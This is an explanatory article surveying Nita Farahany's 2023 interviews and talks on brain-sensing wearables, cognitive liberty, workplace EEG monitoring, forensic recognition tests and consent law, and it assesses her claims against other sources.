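# Nita Farahany's 2023 interviews and talks on brain privacy

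## The book, the brain sensors and the right Farahany proposed

Nita Farahany is an American legal scholar and philosopher who holds the Robinson O. Everett chair at Duke University, where she founded the Duke Initiative for Science & Society. She served on Obama's Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues from 2010 to 2017. St. Martin's Press published her book *The Battle for Your Brain* on 14 March 2023, and she spent much of that year discussing it on radio, television, podcasts and conference stages. She spoke about neurotechnology, which includes devices that record activity in the brain or nervous system and devices that stimulate it. She argued that companies were about to put such devices into ordinary earbuds, headphones and watches, and that people first needed a new human right, which she called cognitive liberty.

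She had been working on the idea for more than a decade. In Voices of VR's *“Battle for Your Brain” Author Nita Farahany on Establishing Cognitive Liberty*, she traced it to 2011 and 2012, when companies were offering criminal defendants lie detection by brain scan and she was asking whether American law protected a brain from a search. She wrote a book proposal in 2012 and then set it aside. A 2018 presentation by CTRL-labs, a startup developing a wristband for controlling computers, prompted her to return to it. The presenter, as she recalled to Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast 80,000 Hours, waved both hands, compared them to sledgehammers, and asked why people couldn't operate octopus-like tentacles instead. The presentation convinced Farahany that brain sensors would soon stop being a niche product for people who meditate. She expected Apple to buy the startup. Meta bought it a year later,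 and she started writing.

Farahany also drew on her family's history in Iran, where her parents grew up. In NPR's *This law and philosophy professor warns neurotechnology is also a danger*, she told Ailsa Chang that relatives there were afraid to tell her family what was happening during the Green Revolution.

What Farahany said on the tour depended a good deal on how long she had. Chang's interview and Walter Isaacson's for PBS, *Defending the Right to Think Freely in the Age of Neurotech* (2023), left room for a definition and a handful of worrying examples. She gave the technical qualifications mostly in podcasts, speaking with the physicist Sean Carroll for over an hour on *Mindscape* and with Rodriguez for almost two. Emily Jashinsky interviewed her for *The Federalist*, a conservative magazine, in *Neurotech Poses An Immediate Threat To Our ‘Last Bastion Of Freedom’* (2023), where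 Farahany said she thought everybody could agree that brains deserve special protection.

Wendell Wallach talked to Farahany for the Carnegie Council, and her Duke colleague Jeff Ward talked to her in Duke Law's *The Battle for Your Brain*. The Boston public radio station WBUR (2024) rebroadcast its programme with her a year after it first aired. Rose Scott interviewed her for Atlanta's public station in WABE's *Duke professor discusses her new book ‘The Battle for Your Brain’* (2023). Duke Law Magazine's *Q&A* is a conversation between her and David Hoffman, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Duke, and it lists Davos, South by Southwest and TED2023 among the places she has spoken. Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Your right to mental privacy in the age of brain-sensing tech* summarises her TED talk.

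| Date in 2023 | Outlet or event | Host or interviewer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | World Economic Forum, Davos | – | Talk |
| March | South by Southwest | – | Talk |
| March | Duke Law | Jeff Ward | Podcast |
| 8 March (recorded) | Voices of VR | Kent Bye | Podcast |
| 13 March | *Mindscape* | Sean Carroll | Podcast |
| 14 March | NPR, *All Things Considered* | Ailsa Chang | Radio |
| 15 March | *The Federalist Radio Hour* | Emily Jashinsky | Podcast |
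| 17 March | WBUR, *On Point* | Meghna Chakrabarti | Radio |
| Spring | Carnegie Council | Wendell Wallach | Podcast |
| 6 April | WABE, *Closer Look* | Rose Scott | Radio |
| 10 April | Duke law library, later in Duke Law Magazine | David Hoffman | Public conversation |
| April | TED2023 | – | Talk |
| 18 April | PBS | Walter Isaacson | Television |
| December | 80,000 Hours | Luisa Rodriguez | Podcast |

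### What a sensor on the scalp picks up

Nearly every brain wearable Farahany described, including earbuds, headbands and caps, relies on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or in the ear. She explained it most fully to Carroll. Whenever a person thinks, feels or does anything, neurons fire, and each gives off an electrical discharge. A single discharge is far too weak to detect from outside the head, but when hundreds of thousands of neurons fire together, their discharges add up to a pattern. Part of that pattern gets through the skull to the skin, where an electrode picks it up as a small, fast-changing voltage.

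In a clinic, a technician fits a cap with 128 electrodes and applies each one to a precise spot with gel, so that the brain's electrical signals pass easily from skin to metal. Farahany estimates that earbuds or headphones have between 2 and 30 electrodes. These sit dry against the skin, wherever the wearer has put them. Having fewer electrodes makes it harder for the software to work out where a signal came from. Dry contact conducts worse than gel, and a slightly crooked headband changes what the sensors pick up. Walking, blinking and jaw clenching also produce electrical signals, often stronger than the brain's.

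Software has to compensate for the small number of electrodes, and Farahany explained to 80,000 Hours how developers build it. They begin with medical-grade recordings of people known to be bored, engaged, paying attention or letting their minds wander. They then record the same states with only a few electrodes and train a program to find what remains of each pattern. The finished device compares a wearer's signal with those patterns and reports a match, perhaps as a score for focus or fatigue. Because brains differ, each wearer also has to calibrate the device. A gamer might do this by practising pushing a box left and right by thought.

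In March Farahany told Carroll that simple surface electrodes could already track attention, mind wandering and basic moods, and that in some studies researchers had reconstructed shapes, numbers and even faces from EEG. She said that wearing them continuously might reveal an epileptic seizure an hour ahead, or the earliest electrical traces of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. A few electrodes can pick up drowsiness because it changes the broad rhythm of an EEG recording. Detecting an early tumour with headphones is a much bigger claim, and she cited no study for it on the air. By December she was more guarded even about attention. She told Rodriguez that the field was "still somewhat of a mess" and that many neuroscientists suspected companies were measuring eye blinks and muscle twitches. If so, a focus score could partly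 reflect how often the wearer blinks.

At the launch she did not expect surface EEG ever to transcribe someone's inner monologue, although she invited Carroll to check back in five years. She made an exception for other kinds of sensor. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson was developing a helmet that shines near-infrared light into the head, and she said her prediction might no longer hold if that technology reached consumers.

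### The wristband

The CTRL-labs device uses electromyography (EMG), which records electrical activity in muscles. To move a finger, the brain sends a command through the spinal cord and motor neurons to muscles in the forearm, whose fibres give off a burst of electricity as they respond. Electrodes at the wrist record the burst, and software uses it to identify the movement the wearer intended, even when the movement is very slight.

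Farahany regularly described this as picking up "brain activity as it goes from your brain down your arm", using almost the same words to Carroll, Isaacson, Ward and Rodriguez. The description is loose, because the electrodes record muscle signals, which reflect only the commands that have reached the muscle. A headband might register disgust at a friend's new couch (one of her favourite examples), but a wristband would register it only if it made the hand move.

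Kent Bye pressed her on this point for Voices of VR. He had asked people at Meta how they would protect data from the wristband, and they had replied that it was just movement data. Farahany answered that EMG was "fair game" because of what others could infer from it, including a person's health, an intention to type and even sexual fantasies, which she said can involve motor neurons. She granted that some of these inferences would be less sensitive than others. This is a better argument than her usual shorthand, since it covers private medical information such as a tremor wherever a sensor detects it, and doesn't require anyone to call muscle signals brain activity.

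### Cognitive liberty and its three parts

Farahany cared more about inferences than sensors, so she wanted a right that covered more than neurotechnology. She proposed cognitive liberty, which she briefly defined to NPR as the right to "self-determination over our brains and mental experiences". Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire had used the phrase before her, campaigning under it from about 2000 through their Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics in California. Farahany's version has three parts, each extending an existing right in international law.

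Mental privacy is the broadest of these rights. It covers everything that goes on in a brain, conscious or not, including emotions, automatic reactions and states such as tiredness. Like other privacy rights, it can give way to a strong enough public interest, such as knowing whether a truck driver is falling asleep.

Freedom of thought covers much less, and Farahany treats it as absolute. It protects what she calls the inner monologue, meaning a person's complex thoughts and mental images, from interception, manipulation and punishment. She kept it narrow because people constantly try to read and change each other's minds, and an absolute right against that would make everyone an offender. In Thought Economics' *A new dawn of brain tracking and hacking is coming*, she gave the example of her three-year-old, who manipulates her to get a popsicle, which she did not want the law to treat as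 a violation.

The third part is individual self-determination. International law already recognises self-determination for peoples, and she wanted to extend it to individuals, giving each person a right to information about their own brain and a right to change it.

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste had led a campaign for "neurorights", and Bye understood him to regard mental privacy itself as close to absolute. Farahany thought the campaigners had conflated the complex thoughts that people most want to protect with privacy, which the law has always balanced against other interests. Her version fits existing doctrine better, but it has an awkward consequence. If EEG earbuds can pick up moods and attention but not an inner monologue, what they collect falls mostly under mental privacy, which other interests can outweigh, while the absolute protection mainly covers what the earbuds can't yet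 detect.

### A right to use the technology

On PBS, Isaacson asked whether cognitive liberty also includes the freedom to use these devices, and Farahany agreed that it does. She has had debilitating migraines since childhood and said in McKinsey's *Author Talks* that she has tried every kind of medication and every device, including EEG headsets, transcranial direct-current stimulation (a weak current through the scalp) and transcranial magnetic stimulation (magnetic pulses aimed at the brain). She told Isaacson that she used neurofeedback to lower the stress that triggers her migraines. In neurofeedback, a device shows wearers their own brain activity so they can learn to change it. Stimulation devices sometimes replaced medication. *Judicature*, the Duke journal for judges, which published Judge Paul Grimm's interview with her, also gives migraine relief as an example of what neural wearables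 can do.

Her own case explains why she never called for a ban and why the right extends to changes that other people might think unwise. She believes people should be free to enhance their brains and equally free to slow them down or erase a painful memory, something she had tried to do herself. When Duke classed the use of unprescribed cognitive enhancers as cheating, she disagreed. A reviewer in the *New York Review of Books* objected that none of the enhancers work. Farahany told Rodriguez that this was beside the point, since she was asking whether people should be allowed to use enhancers that did work. That is a fair reply on the ethics, though the objection affects how much the freedom is worth at present.

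Farahany did set limits, based on John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain actions that harm others. In her Thought Economics interview, she tested them on propranolol, a drug that can dull the fear attached to a memory if someone takes it soon after a trauma. She thought a soldier with post-traumatic stress should obviously have relief. But if soldiers took the drug after bombing civilians, and the public took it after watching the news, she thought everyone would lose some of the horror that keeps them from bombing civilians again. She offered no formula for such cases and wanted the public to deliberate and decide.

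### Why she expected people to wear the sensors

By 2023 anyone could buy an EEG headband, but few people had. Farahany thought this was because hardly anyone wants a separate gadget for monitoring their brain. Plenty of people want earbuds, headphones and watches, though, and manufacturers can add brain sensors to those. She compared them with the heart-rate sensor in a smartwatch, which many buyers prefer to have. Brain sensors would track focus, stress and signs of cognitive decline, and might eventually replace the mouse and keyboard.

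Farahany doubted that privacy worries would hold buyers back for long. Some of her students at Duke shared their location with hundreds of friends, and people were already posting their brain data in online forums for comment. She also told Carroll about an IKEA shop in Brussels that sold limited-edition rugs by artists only to customers whose EEG headset registered love for the rug. Customers happily put the headset on. This shows how little people worry about a sensor when they are offered something nice, but a few minutes in a shop is weak evidence about what they would wear all day. Farahany had also met some resistance. When she told people that a device might decode what they were feeling, most were terrified, which rarely happened when she talked about other kinds of data.

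Her forecasts were often specific about timing. She told Jashinsky that several companies would launch everyday products with brain sensors that spring, including focus-tracking headphones from a major manufacturer. She said LG had just announced earbuds and Apple held relevant patents. On PBS she named Meta, Snap, Microsoft and Apple as companies starting to build sensors into everyday devices. In December she cited Meta's work on a watch and an Apple patent on EEG sensors in AirPods as evidence in her conversation with Rodriguez.

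The products have come more slowly than that, mostly from smaller firms. The closest match to the headphones is the MW75 Neuro, which the audio company Master & Dynamic and the startup Neurable released in September 2024, well over a year later than she expected. It has EEG sensors in the ear cushions and tracks focus, much as she described. EEG earbuds also exist, such as the MN8 from the specialist maker Emotiv. Apple's AirPods Pro 3, released in September 2025, added a body sensor, but it measures heart rate.

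Meta's wristband is Farahany's clearest successful prediction, because she picked the right company and the right part of the body years ahead. Meta began selling it in the United States in September 2025 as the Neural Band, together with a pair of display glasses that wearers control by making small finger movements with the band on. Of the big technology companies, Meta did the most to prove her right about wearables, but its band records muscle signals at the wrist and has no sensor near the head.

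When Ward asked Farahany to describe the best possible March 2028, she said she hoped brain wearables would be in general use, and that their owners would look after their own mental health and share data with researchers only when they chose to. In late 2026, EEG still looks like a specialist product, and it would have to spread very fast to be in general use by March 2028.

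## Davos and the dispute over monitoring workers' brains, January and February 2023

On 19 January 2023, eight weeks before the book came out, Farahany gave a talk that made her a target online. She was speaking in Davos, Switzerland, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of company executives and heads of government. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, moderated the half-hour session. The World Economic Forum's *Ready for Brain Transparency?* (2023) billed it as a discussion of how to protect privacy and freedom as neurotechnology improves. Farahany had earlier asked a Davos audience how they would feel if a boss insisted on monitoring their brains, according to the World Economic Forum's *They're already here* (2016).

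Farahany opened her talk with a cartoon, described here from an account by Norbert Häring, a German economics journalist who detested the talk. An office worker checks her own brain data and is pleased with how productive she has been. When her thoughts drift to a colleague she fancies, she quickly turns them back to work, because her boss can see the data too and the firm forbids office romances. The boss, impressed by her brain data for the last quarter, gives her a bonus. The next day police arrest a colleague for fraud and collect the whole office's brain data to look for accomplices. The worker has been secretly planning a start-up with him, and she worries that her brain activity will make her look guilty.

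Farahany then told the audience that the technology for all this already existed. She began her case for using it at work with safety. She described a fatal crash in which a truck driver had fallen asleep, and said a cap with electrodes could have warned his employer. "We as a society should want that," she said, as quoted in TheBlaze's *What you think, what you feel*.

She then turned to productivity, saying that nine in ten employees admitted to wasting some time at work and that 80% of companies used "bossware", tools that track what employees do. She said surveillance for productivity had become normal, "maybe with good reason", a remark that the technology site Futurism highlighted. Her 80% figure is about right. Muhl and Andorno (2023) cite a survey of 2,000 employers in which 78% reported using monitoring software, though this means software on computers, not sensors worn on the head.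 She also described earbuds that detect whether a wearer is working or browsing the web, and a robot that hands out tasks more slowly when the person working with it is stressed.

Farahany also gave many warnings in the talk. *Hackable humans at WEF* (2023), published by The Sociable that day, quoted her as saying that brain surveillance could "exploit and bring to the surface our most secret self" and threatened to become "a tool of oppression". She said that tracking productivity often damages morale, and she wanted employees to have the attention readings for their own use. She urged companies to act as if a right to mental privacy already existed, without waiting for governments. A firm that monitored for fatigue, she said, should collect only that and ignore amorous feelings. Thompson joked that, speaking as a CEO, he was sure all CEOs would use the technology responsibly, and both Farahany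 and the audience laughed.

### The clips and the columns

Most of this was missing from the four-and-a-half-minute clip that circulated on Telegram. The clip was built around the cartoon, and its caption said the speaker had explained how bosses would use brain data to make workers "more productive". In *Will brainwave data from earpods be used for workplace surveillance?* (2023), Black Dot Research compared the clip with the full session and correctly concluded that it misrepresented Farahany. But Black Dot also declared it false that brain data would be used for workplace surveillance. That goes too far, since Farahany had said in the same session that thousands of companies were already monitoring employees for fatigue.

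The hostile press coverage drew on more of the talk. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, wrote that she had "hyped" the technology, but it reported her condition that employees be free to refuse attention tracking. Futurism accused her of offering a false choice between good and bad brain monitoring when people might want none. It also asked why employees who have no say over surveillance now would have any later. The Battleground's *Always Under Surveillance* (2023) was more sympathetic. Its writer thought she made excellent points about a "nightmare technology", but found it hard to know how accurate the technology was or how many firms used it.

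Hamilton Nolan, a labour journalist, argued in a *Guardian* column that Farahany had played down the danger. He suggested that her "professional milieu" had led her to believe companies would not commit "the most unspeakable acts imaginable" for extra profit. When Jashinsky read her part of the column in March, Farahany replied that she had made the point about companies in the talk too. She said she had shown the cartoon as a dystopia to worry about, but people who saw only short clips had taken it for a proposal. She saw one benefit, which was that they were at least now talking about the subject.

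Her reply is a good answer to the clips. A story that ends with police going through an innocent woman's brain data is plainly a warning, so she wasn't advocating the world in the cartoon. It is a weaker answer to Nolan, who had reason to think she trusted employers too much. The safeguards she offered that day depended largely on companies restraining themselves, and Thompson's joke was funny because nobody in the room quite believed they would. She also told executives that productivity surveillance might be justified before telling them what was wrong with it.

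Her emphasis shifted over the next few months. At a webinar covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Fighting for our cognitive liberty* (2023), she said that employers were already monitoring brains and that everyone should be worried. Even Futurism later called her a neurotechnology "critic" and quoted her on "involuntary neural surveillance".

### SmartCap and sleepy drivers

Farahany's main example of brain monitoring at work was SmartCap, which began in an Australian mining research centre. The device is a band with EEG sensors that fits inside a hard hat or baseball cap. Software uses the signal to score the wearer from 1 (fully alert) to 5 (asleep).

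*Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a case study by the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes how employers use the scores from an unnamed headband that closely matches SmartCap. The band sends its results to a phone or display in the cab. At level 4, the driver gets a last chance to sit up or take a break. After two minutes at that level, the system alerts the employer, who might tell the driver to pull over. In 2012 one mine made the band compulsory for drivers of its 83 haul trucks, and EU-OSHA reports that fatigue incidents fell almost to zero. But the mine already had a fatigue programme, and the account has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the band.

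Isaacson told Farahany on PBS that using SmartCap on truckers "sounds like a pretty good idea to me" and asked whether he was wrong. She said it probably was a good idea if done well, because this was a case where mental privacy could give way to public safety. Drivers can't always monitor their own fatigue. In Welcome to the Jungle's *How neurotech could boost your performance at work*, Farahany says that most people are poor judges of it.

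Her approval depended on how little the employer learns. She praised SmartCap for overwriting the raw recording on the device and passing on only the score. Wearables Insider (2015) likewise reported that the brainwave record did not go to the central monitor. But accumulated scores can also reveal a lot. Recycling Today's *SmartCap Technologies fatigue app available on Geotab Marketplace* mentions "individual profiling" among the cloud features, and EU-OSHA says that managers can see fatigue results on a map alongside each vehicle's location. Even without the raw EEG, an employer could therefore keep a long record of when and where a particular driver gets tired, which might suggest a sleep disorder or count against the driver when a contract comes up for renewal.

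Farahany's figure for how many companies use such devices is also doubtful. At Davos she said that employees in 5,000 companies already had their brain activity monitored for fatigue. In December she told 80,000 Hours that more than 5,000 companies had "already used" SmartCap, without saying where the number came from.

Judging roughly from SmartCap's finances, it seems unlikely that 5,000 companies were routinely monitoring their staff with its product. Equipment World's *SmartCap integrates camera-free worker fatigue monitoring into hard hats* put the typical price at about $2 per person per day in mining and $1 in trucking. If 5,000 companies had each used it on ten workers for 250 days a year at the lower price, SmartCap would have taken in $12.5 million a year. But Mining Magazine's *Wenco acquires SmartCap* reports that the whole business was worth A$15 million, or about US$11 million,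 in 2017. The business may have grown after that, and the 5,000 may include every company that ever tried a few bands.

Farahany told Isaacson that she knew of no employer in the United States that required brain sensors, except possibly a trucking company in a trial that SmartCap had reported.

### Attention, consent and a pay rise

Attention scoring uses similar hardware for a different purpose. In *Neurotech at Work* (2023), an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Farahany discussed Emotiv's MN8 earbuds, which monitor attention in real time. Welcome to the Jungle reports that they can notify managers as well as wearers when focus drops. Farahany was happy for people to use such earbuds on themselves, but she told Rodriguez that an employer using them on staff was "super creepy and problematic", because employers already have so much power over employees and watch them so closely. A daydreaming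 office worker also doesn't put anyone's life at risk, so employers have a much weaker reason to intrude on the worker's privacy.

Carroll asked what employees' consent was worth if a company could call the brain test voluntary but refuse to hire anyone who declined it. Farahany agreed with him. She said that the option to quit, which people often point to, doesn't help an unhappy employee when every employer has the same policy. She proposed making privacy the default and requiring employers to justify a narrow exception, even if the employee had signed something.

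She applied this to hiring. When she worked in consulting, firms had applicants reason aloud through a business problem. An EEG recording of the same exercise might reveal that an applicant was neuroatypical. If the recording gave the firm no other useful information, she said, the firm should stick with the oral test. She thought brain data could sometimes add something, and cited a study in which it distinguished novice surgeons from proficient ones more reliably than the existing test. Her argument is a good answer to Carroll because it doesn't rely on consent, though it requires someone outside the company to decide what counts as a good enough reason.

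Farahany thought existing law didn't do that. In an extract from her book in Fast Company Middle East, she wrote that people feared what employers might do with brain data far more than what governments, insurers or hackers might. She thought they were right to, since European data protection law accepts efficiency as a legitimate reason for collecting employee data. She told Jashinsky that a few American states, including Illinois and Texas, require employers to disclose what biometric data they collect and why. She wanted employers to set this out in the staff handbook and to have a duty to discard everything else. But she doubted that disclosure was enough, because an employer could say it needed to measure boredom to find out whether people worked better at home.

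Farahany's most detailed example, which she told to Rodriguez, was about pay. She aimed it at libertarians who trust employers and employees to strike their own bargains. An employee takes a call wearing company earbuds that record brain activity. Her boss offers her a 2% raise. She is thrilled but hides it, thanks him and says she had hoped for 10%, though asking frightens her. The boss says he'll think about it, then looks at the data and sees joy at 2% and fear at 10%. The company could easily afford 10%, but the next day he tells her that 2% is all it can manage, and she accepts with relief. On a salary of $100,000, the recording has cost her $8,000 a year.

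The boss can gain an advantage without reading the employee's thoughts. Bargaining works partly because neither side knows the other's limit, but here he gets a clue to the least she would accept, while she gets none to the most he would offer. The clue could mislead him, because people can be delighted by an offer and still leave for a better one, and many feel nervous asking for money they fully expect to get. The example also assumes that earbuds can tell joy from fear during an ordinary phone call, which would be hard with a few dry electrodes. But even a wrong reading could lead the boss to refuse the raise if he believed it.

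Farahany suggested that employers could also use brain data against unions. People's brain activity tends to synchronise when they work closely together, so a company might combine signs of this with its other surveillance to identify employees who were organising. The police in the cartoon looked for accomplices in a similar way.

### What employers have done

Farahany's most alarming evidence that employers were actually scoring workers' attention came from Davos. She told Rodriguez that after her talk, a chief executive told her his company would make a great use case. By her account, it had tried the technology on more than 1,000 employees, tracked whether they were bored or engaged and whether they worked better at home, and used the results in hiring and firing. She named neither the executive nor the company, so nobody else can check the story. If it is accurate, at least one large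 employer had already gone well beyond monitoring fatigue.

Farahany also relied on reports from China. She told Isaacson that employers there had reportedly sent people home because of their brain activity, and she wrote in Duke's alumni magazine that state-run companies regularly monitored thousands of workers, including drivers of high-speed trains. According to TheBlaze, the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2018 that Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric and other Chinese firms were putting sensors in workers' hats to read their emotions and adjust the pace of production. That report supports her claim that companies had deployed the sensors, but it doesn't establish that the readings were accurate or that the practice continued into 2023. She was more careful with Carroll, telling him it was hard to get accurate information about what was happening there.

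Some neuroscientists dismissed the idea of employers reading workers' brainwaves. *Could managers one day read their employees' minds?* (Yarrick-Holmes, 2023) quotes Chris Chambers, a cognitive neuroscientist at Cardiff University, who called it "nonsense" and said that any such EEG product belonged in the "bullshit bin". He said wearable devices were nowhere near good enough to reveal anything meaningful about an employee's thoughts or emotions. By December Farahany shared some of these doubts, but she told Rodriguez that companies were still basing serious decisions about people's livelihoods on such data. Chambers's objection is a reason not to fear mind reading, but workers could still lose their jobs if earbuds mistake blinking for boredom.

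Fatigue monitoring is still the best-documented use of EEG at work. Wenco, the mining technology company that bought SmartCap, was promoting it in January 2026 as an alternative to cameras, which it said perform badly in slow-moving vehicles. The evidence for office work remains thin. Brandt-Rauf's *Brain Monitoring Could Be the Dystopian Future of Work* describes researchers who record people's brains during tasks to improve performance, but still discusses routine monitoring of employees as a possibility.

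European law now makes a distinction similar to Farahany's. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so a mine can keep using SmartCap. The boss with the 2% offer would probably be breaking the law. Attention isn't on the act's list of emotions either, so the legality of focus-tracking earbuds is much less clear.

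## The launch interviews on police, consent and human rights, March and April 2023

In the interviews around publication, interviewers moved from questions about employers to questions about governments. On NPR, Ailsa Chang brought up the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed, and asked whether law enforcement might one day seek warrants to search people's brains. Farahany said she could imagine it, and that governments in the United States and elsewhere were already using so-called brain fingerprinting on suspects. "The science is dubious, but it's happening," she said. She also brought up the practice with Sean Carroll on *Mindscape* and Walter Isaacson on PBS.

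### What a recognition test can show

The test relies on an involuntary reaction that researchers call the P300. When a viewer sees something meaningful among things that mean nothing to them, an EEG shows a small rise in voltage, usually starting about a third of a second later.

Suppose a killer used a hammer with a yellow handle, and the police have kept that detail out of the news. An examiner fits the suspect with an EEG cap and shows him pictures of the yellow hammer mixed in with other tools. A single response is too faint to pick out from the brain's other activity, so each picture appears many times and software averages the responses to each tool. If the yellow hammer reliably produces a bigger response than the rest, the examiner concludes that the suspect recognised it.

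Recognising the hammer doesn't prove guilt, though. Whoever found the body would recognise it too, as would an innocent suspect if a detective had already asked about it, while a killer who never looked at the handle might not recognise it.

Farahany told 80,000 Hours that police in the United Arab Emirates had apparently used the test to obtain murder convictions. Dubai's police publicised one such case in 2021. She also said that Indian police had used similar technology for years, and mentioned "interesting" constitutional challenges there, but did not say how they turned out.

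In 2008 a court in Pune, India, convicted Aditi Sharma of poisoning her former fiancé, relying partly on a test in which she sat silently in an EEG cap and listened to statements such as "I bought arsenic". The software was supposed to tell whether she had done these things or only heard about them, which is a much bigger claim than detecting recognition. That year, a committee led by the director of India's national institute for mental health and neuroscience judged the method unscientific. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled, in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, that police may not force anyone to take such a test, though people may still volunteer.

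"Dubious" is a fair word for the Pune test but a little harsh for the P300 test under laboratory conditions. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Ewout Meijer and colleagues found that the P300 was better than sweating, breathing or heart rate at distinguishing people who knew the hidden details from people who didn't. But most of these experiments used volunteers and mock crimes, where the researchers knew exactly what the "culprit" had seen. Volunteers can also learn to beat the test. In 2004 Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues taught some volunteers to secretly do something, such as wiggle a toe, whenever certain irrelevant items appeared, which made those items meaningful too. The test then caught 18% of guilty volunteers, down from 82%. Researchers have since designed versions that are harder to beat, but there is still little good evidence from real investigations, where nobody may ever know for certain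 what the suspect knew.

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, raised a more general difficulty at *Orwell's Last Fortress of Freedom*, a 2025 Stanford Law School event with Farahany. He said about 40 studies of lie detection by fMRI, a different technique, had found accuracy of roughly 80 to 85%. Those figures describe groups of people, but a court needs to know whether the result is right about a particular defendant.

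American law hasn't settled whether police could compel a recognition test. Carroll opened his episode with the right to remain silent, which comes from the Fifth Amendment's protection against having to testify against oneself. Police can still take a suspect's blood, because blood isn't testimony. A brain's response to a hammer resembles both blood and testimony. When the Supreme Court allowed a compulsory blood test in 1966, it remarked that lie-detector readings might count as testimony. Roth (2024), in *Neurosearches*, notes that no court has explicitly held that the Fifth Amendment bars compelled brain evidence. Roth assumes that it doesn't and looks for protection in the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In an interview published in Duke Law's *Judicature* in 2024, Farahany told Judge Paul Grimm that neither amendment was likely to protect people adequately.

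### The brain alibi

Farahany told Chang that a couple of weeks earlier she would have said that using a person's brain data against them in court was science fiction. Then she found out about a recent case in which a defendant had tried to introduce their own brain data to show that they had been having an epileptic seizure and not assaulting a police officer. Chang said it was like a brain alibi, and Farahany said it literally was one.

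The recording would have shown that the defendant was there but had no control over what their body did. Strictly speaking, that is a different defence from an alibi, which places the accused somewhere else.

By December, Farahany was telling the story more cautiously, and she told 80,000 Hours that she had not been able to verify it. *MIT Technology Review* had reported on it, and she had contacted the woman who mentioned it at a conference. In this version, the defendant had electrodes implanted for epilepsy and had asked the company behind the device for the recordings. Farahany said it would be the first case of its kind, if true.

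The woman was probably Jennifer Chandler, a Canadian law professor at the University of Ottawa who gave a keynote lecture at a brain stimulation conference in Lisbon in February 2023. The university reports that *MIT Technology Review* covered the lecture in a newsletter headed "How your brain data could be used against you". According to the university's summary, recordings from an implant could provide an alibi or count against the accused, but the summary doesn't mention an actual case. Farahany doesn't name a defendant, court or verdict, and the case remains unconfirmed.

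Farahany therefore told a national radio audience a second-hand story as fact, and was less confident about it on a podcast nine months later. The story is still plausible. Some epilepsy implants constantly monitor the brain for signs of a seizure and log what they detect, so a defendant might well ask for the log. A speaker in the National Academies' *Neuroforensics* (2018) described much harder uses, such as detecting lies with deep electrodes, but thought they were far in the future.

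Terry Harrington, an Iowa prisoner serving a life sentence for a 1977 murder, had already tried something similar. In 2000, Lawrence Farwell, who developed brain fingerprinting, gave him a recognition test. Farwell reported that Harrington's brain responses indicated he recognised details of his alibi but not of the crime. A judge admitted the evidence. Iowa's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2003 because the prosecution had withheld police reports, and it didn't rely on the brain test.

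The seizure case worried Farahany because of who else might ask for the recordings. She told Rodriguez that if defendants can get them from the manufacturer, the government can subpoena them too, and people who need an implant to control their seizures would have to consider what it might reveal about them. Rodriguez wondered whether better criminal convictions might be a good thing. Farahany gave the idea "a big no" and compared it to letting the government have a back door into people's brains.

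### Isaacson's objection from liberty

On PBS, Isaacson asked about the freedom to use these devices, objecting that he would be wearing one by choice, perhaps to play a game. Farahany agreed that this was part of his liberty but said that not everyone would have that choice. She mentioned workers and Chinese schoolchildren who had been made to wear sensors, and suspects tested by police.

This doesn't really answer Isaacson, because he had asked about people who weren't under compulsion, and everyone on her list was. Michael McConnell, who hosted the Stanford Law School event, asked her a harder version of the question two years later. He predicted that Americans would give up their cognitive freedom voluntarily, just as they had let companies record everywhere they go because location services are convenient. He also doubted that asking for consent would help much, since people simply agree.

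Farahany largely accepted the prediction. She said that shoppers at L'Oréal perfume counters had happily put on headsets to find out which scent their brains responded to most favourably, and that museum visitors had let exhibits display their brain activity next to the art for nothing but the novelty. She thought many of them didn't recognise the risks. She also argued that even people who did might soon have no real choice, if using the next generation of computers required them to sign away their brain data.

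Farahany told Jashinsky that people now have to opt out if they don't want a company to use their data, and that cognitive liberty would require the company to get them to opt in. She said in Duke Law's *Judicature* that companies should need explicit consent for each use.

Chile has tested something close to this. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped put protection for brain activity into the constitution, bought a headset from Emotiv and took the company to court over its use of his recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had needed his explicit consent to use his brain data for research, and ordered it to delete the data. A rule like this is a much better reply to Isaacson than Farahany's on television, because it lets him play his game without handing over the recording. It is less of an answer to McConnell, because someone who clicks "agree" on everything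 will probably click it for brain data too.

### Carroll's 99% scan

Carroll raised the opposite objection, playing a congressional candidate's campaign manager. He imagined a technology that could tell "with 99% confidence" whether a person would become a terrorist or commit a murder, and complained that "they won't let us use it".

Farahany replied that cognitive liberty wouldn't forbid such a scan outright, because mental privacy "isn't absolute". She could imagine an exception in limited national security circumstances. Officials would need "incredibly compelling evidence" about a particular person. The scan would have to give them the information they needed and be the least intrusive way to get it, and the alternatives would have to be far more barbaric.

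Farahany's condition about a particular person matters more than she had time to explain. Suppose the scan is right 99% of the time, both about future killers and about everyone else, and a government scans a million people, 100 of whom will kill someone. It flags 99 of the killers, but also 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999, so about 99% of the people it flags are harmless. If officials instead scan only people against whom they already have strong evidence, and half of those people are dangerous, then 99% of the people it flags are dangerous. So Farahany had a good reason to refuse mass screening, even with a scanner as accurate as Carroll's.

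Her condition about barbaric alternatives is weaker. In a December interview with 80,000 Hours, she returned to it, asking whether interrogating a person's brain about a bomb that was about to go off might be better than the other methods in use, and left the question open. If the other method is torture, international law already bans it without exception, so a government can't justify a brain scan by offering not to torture.

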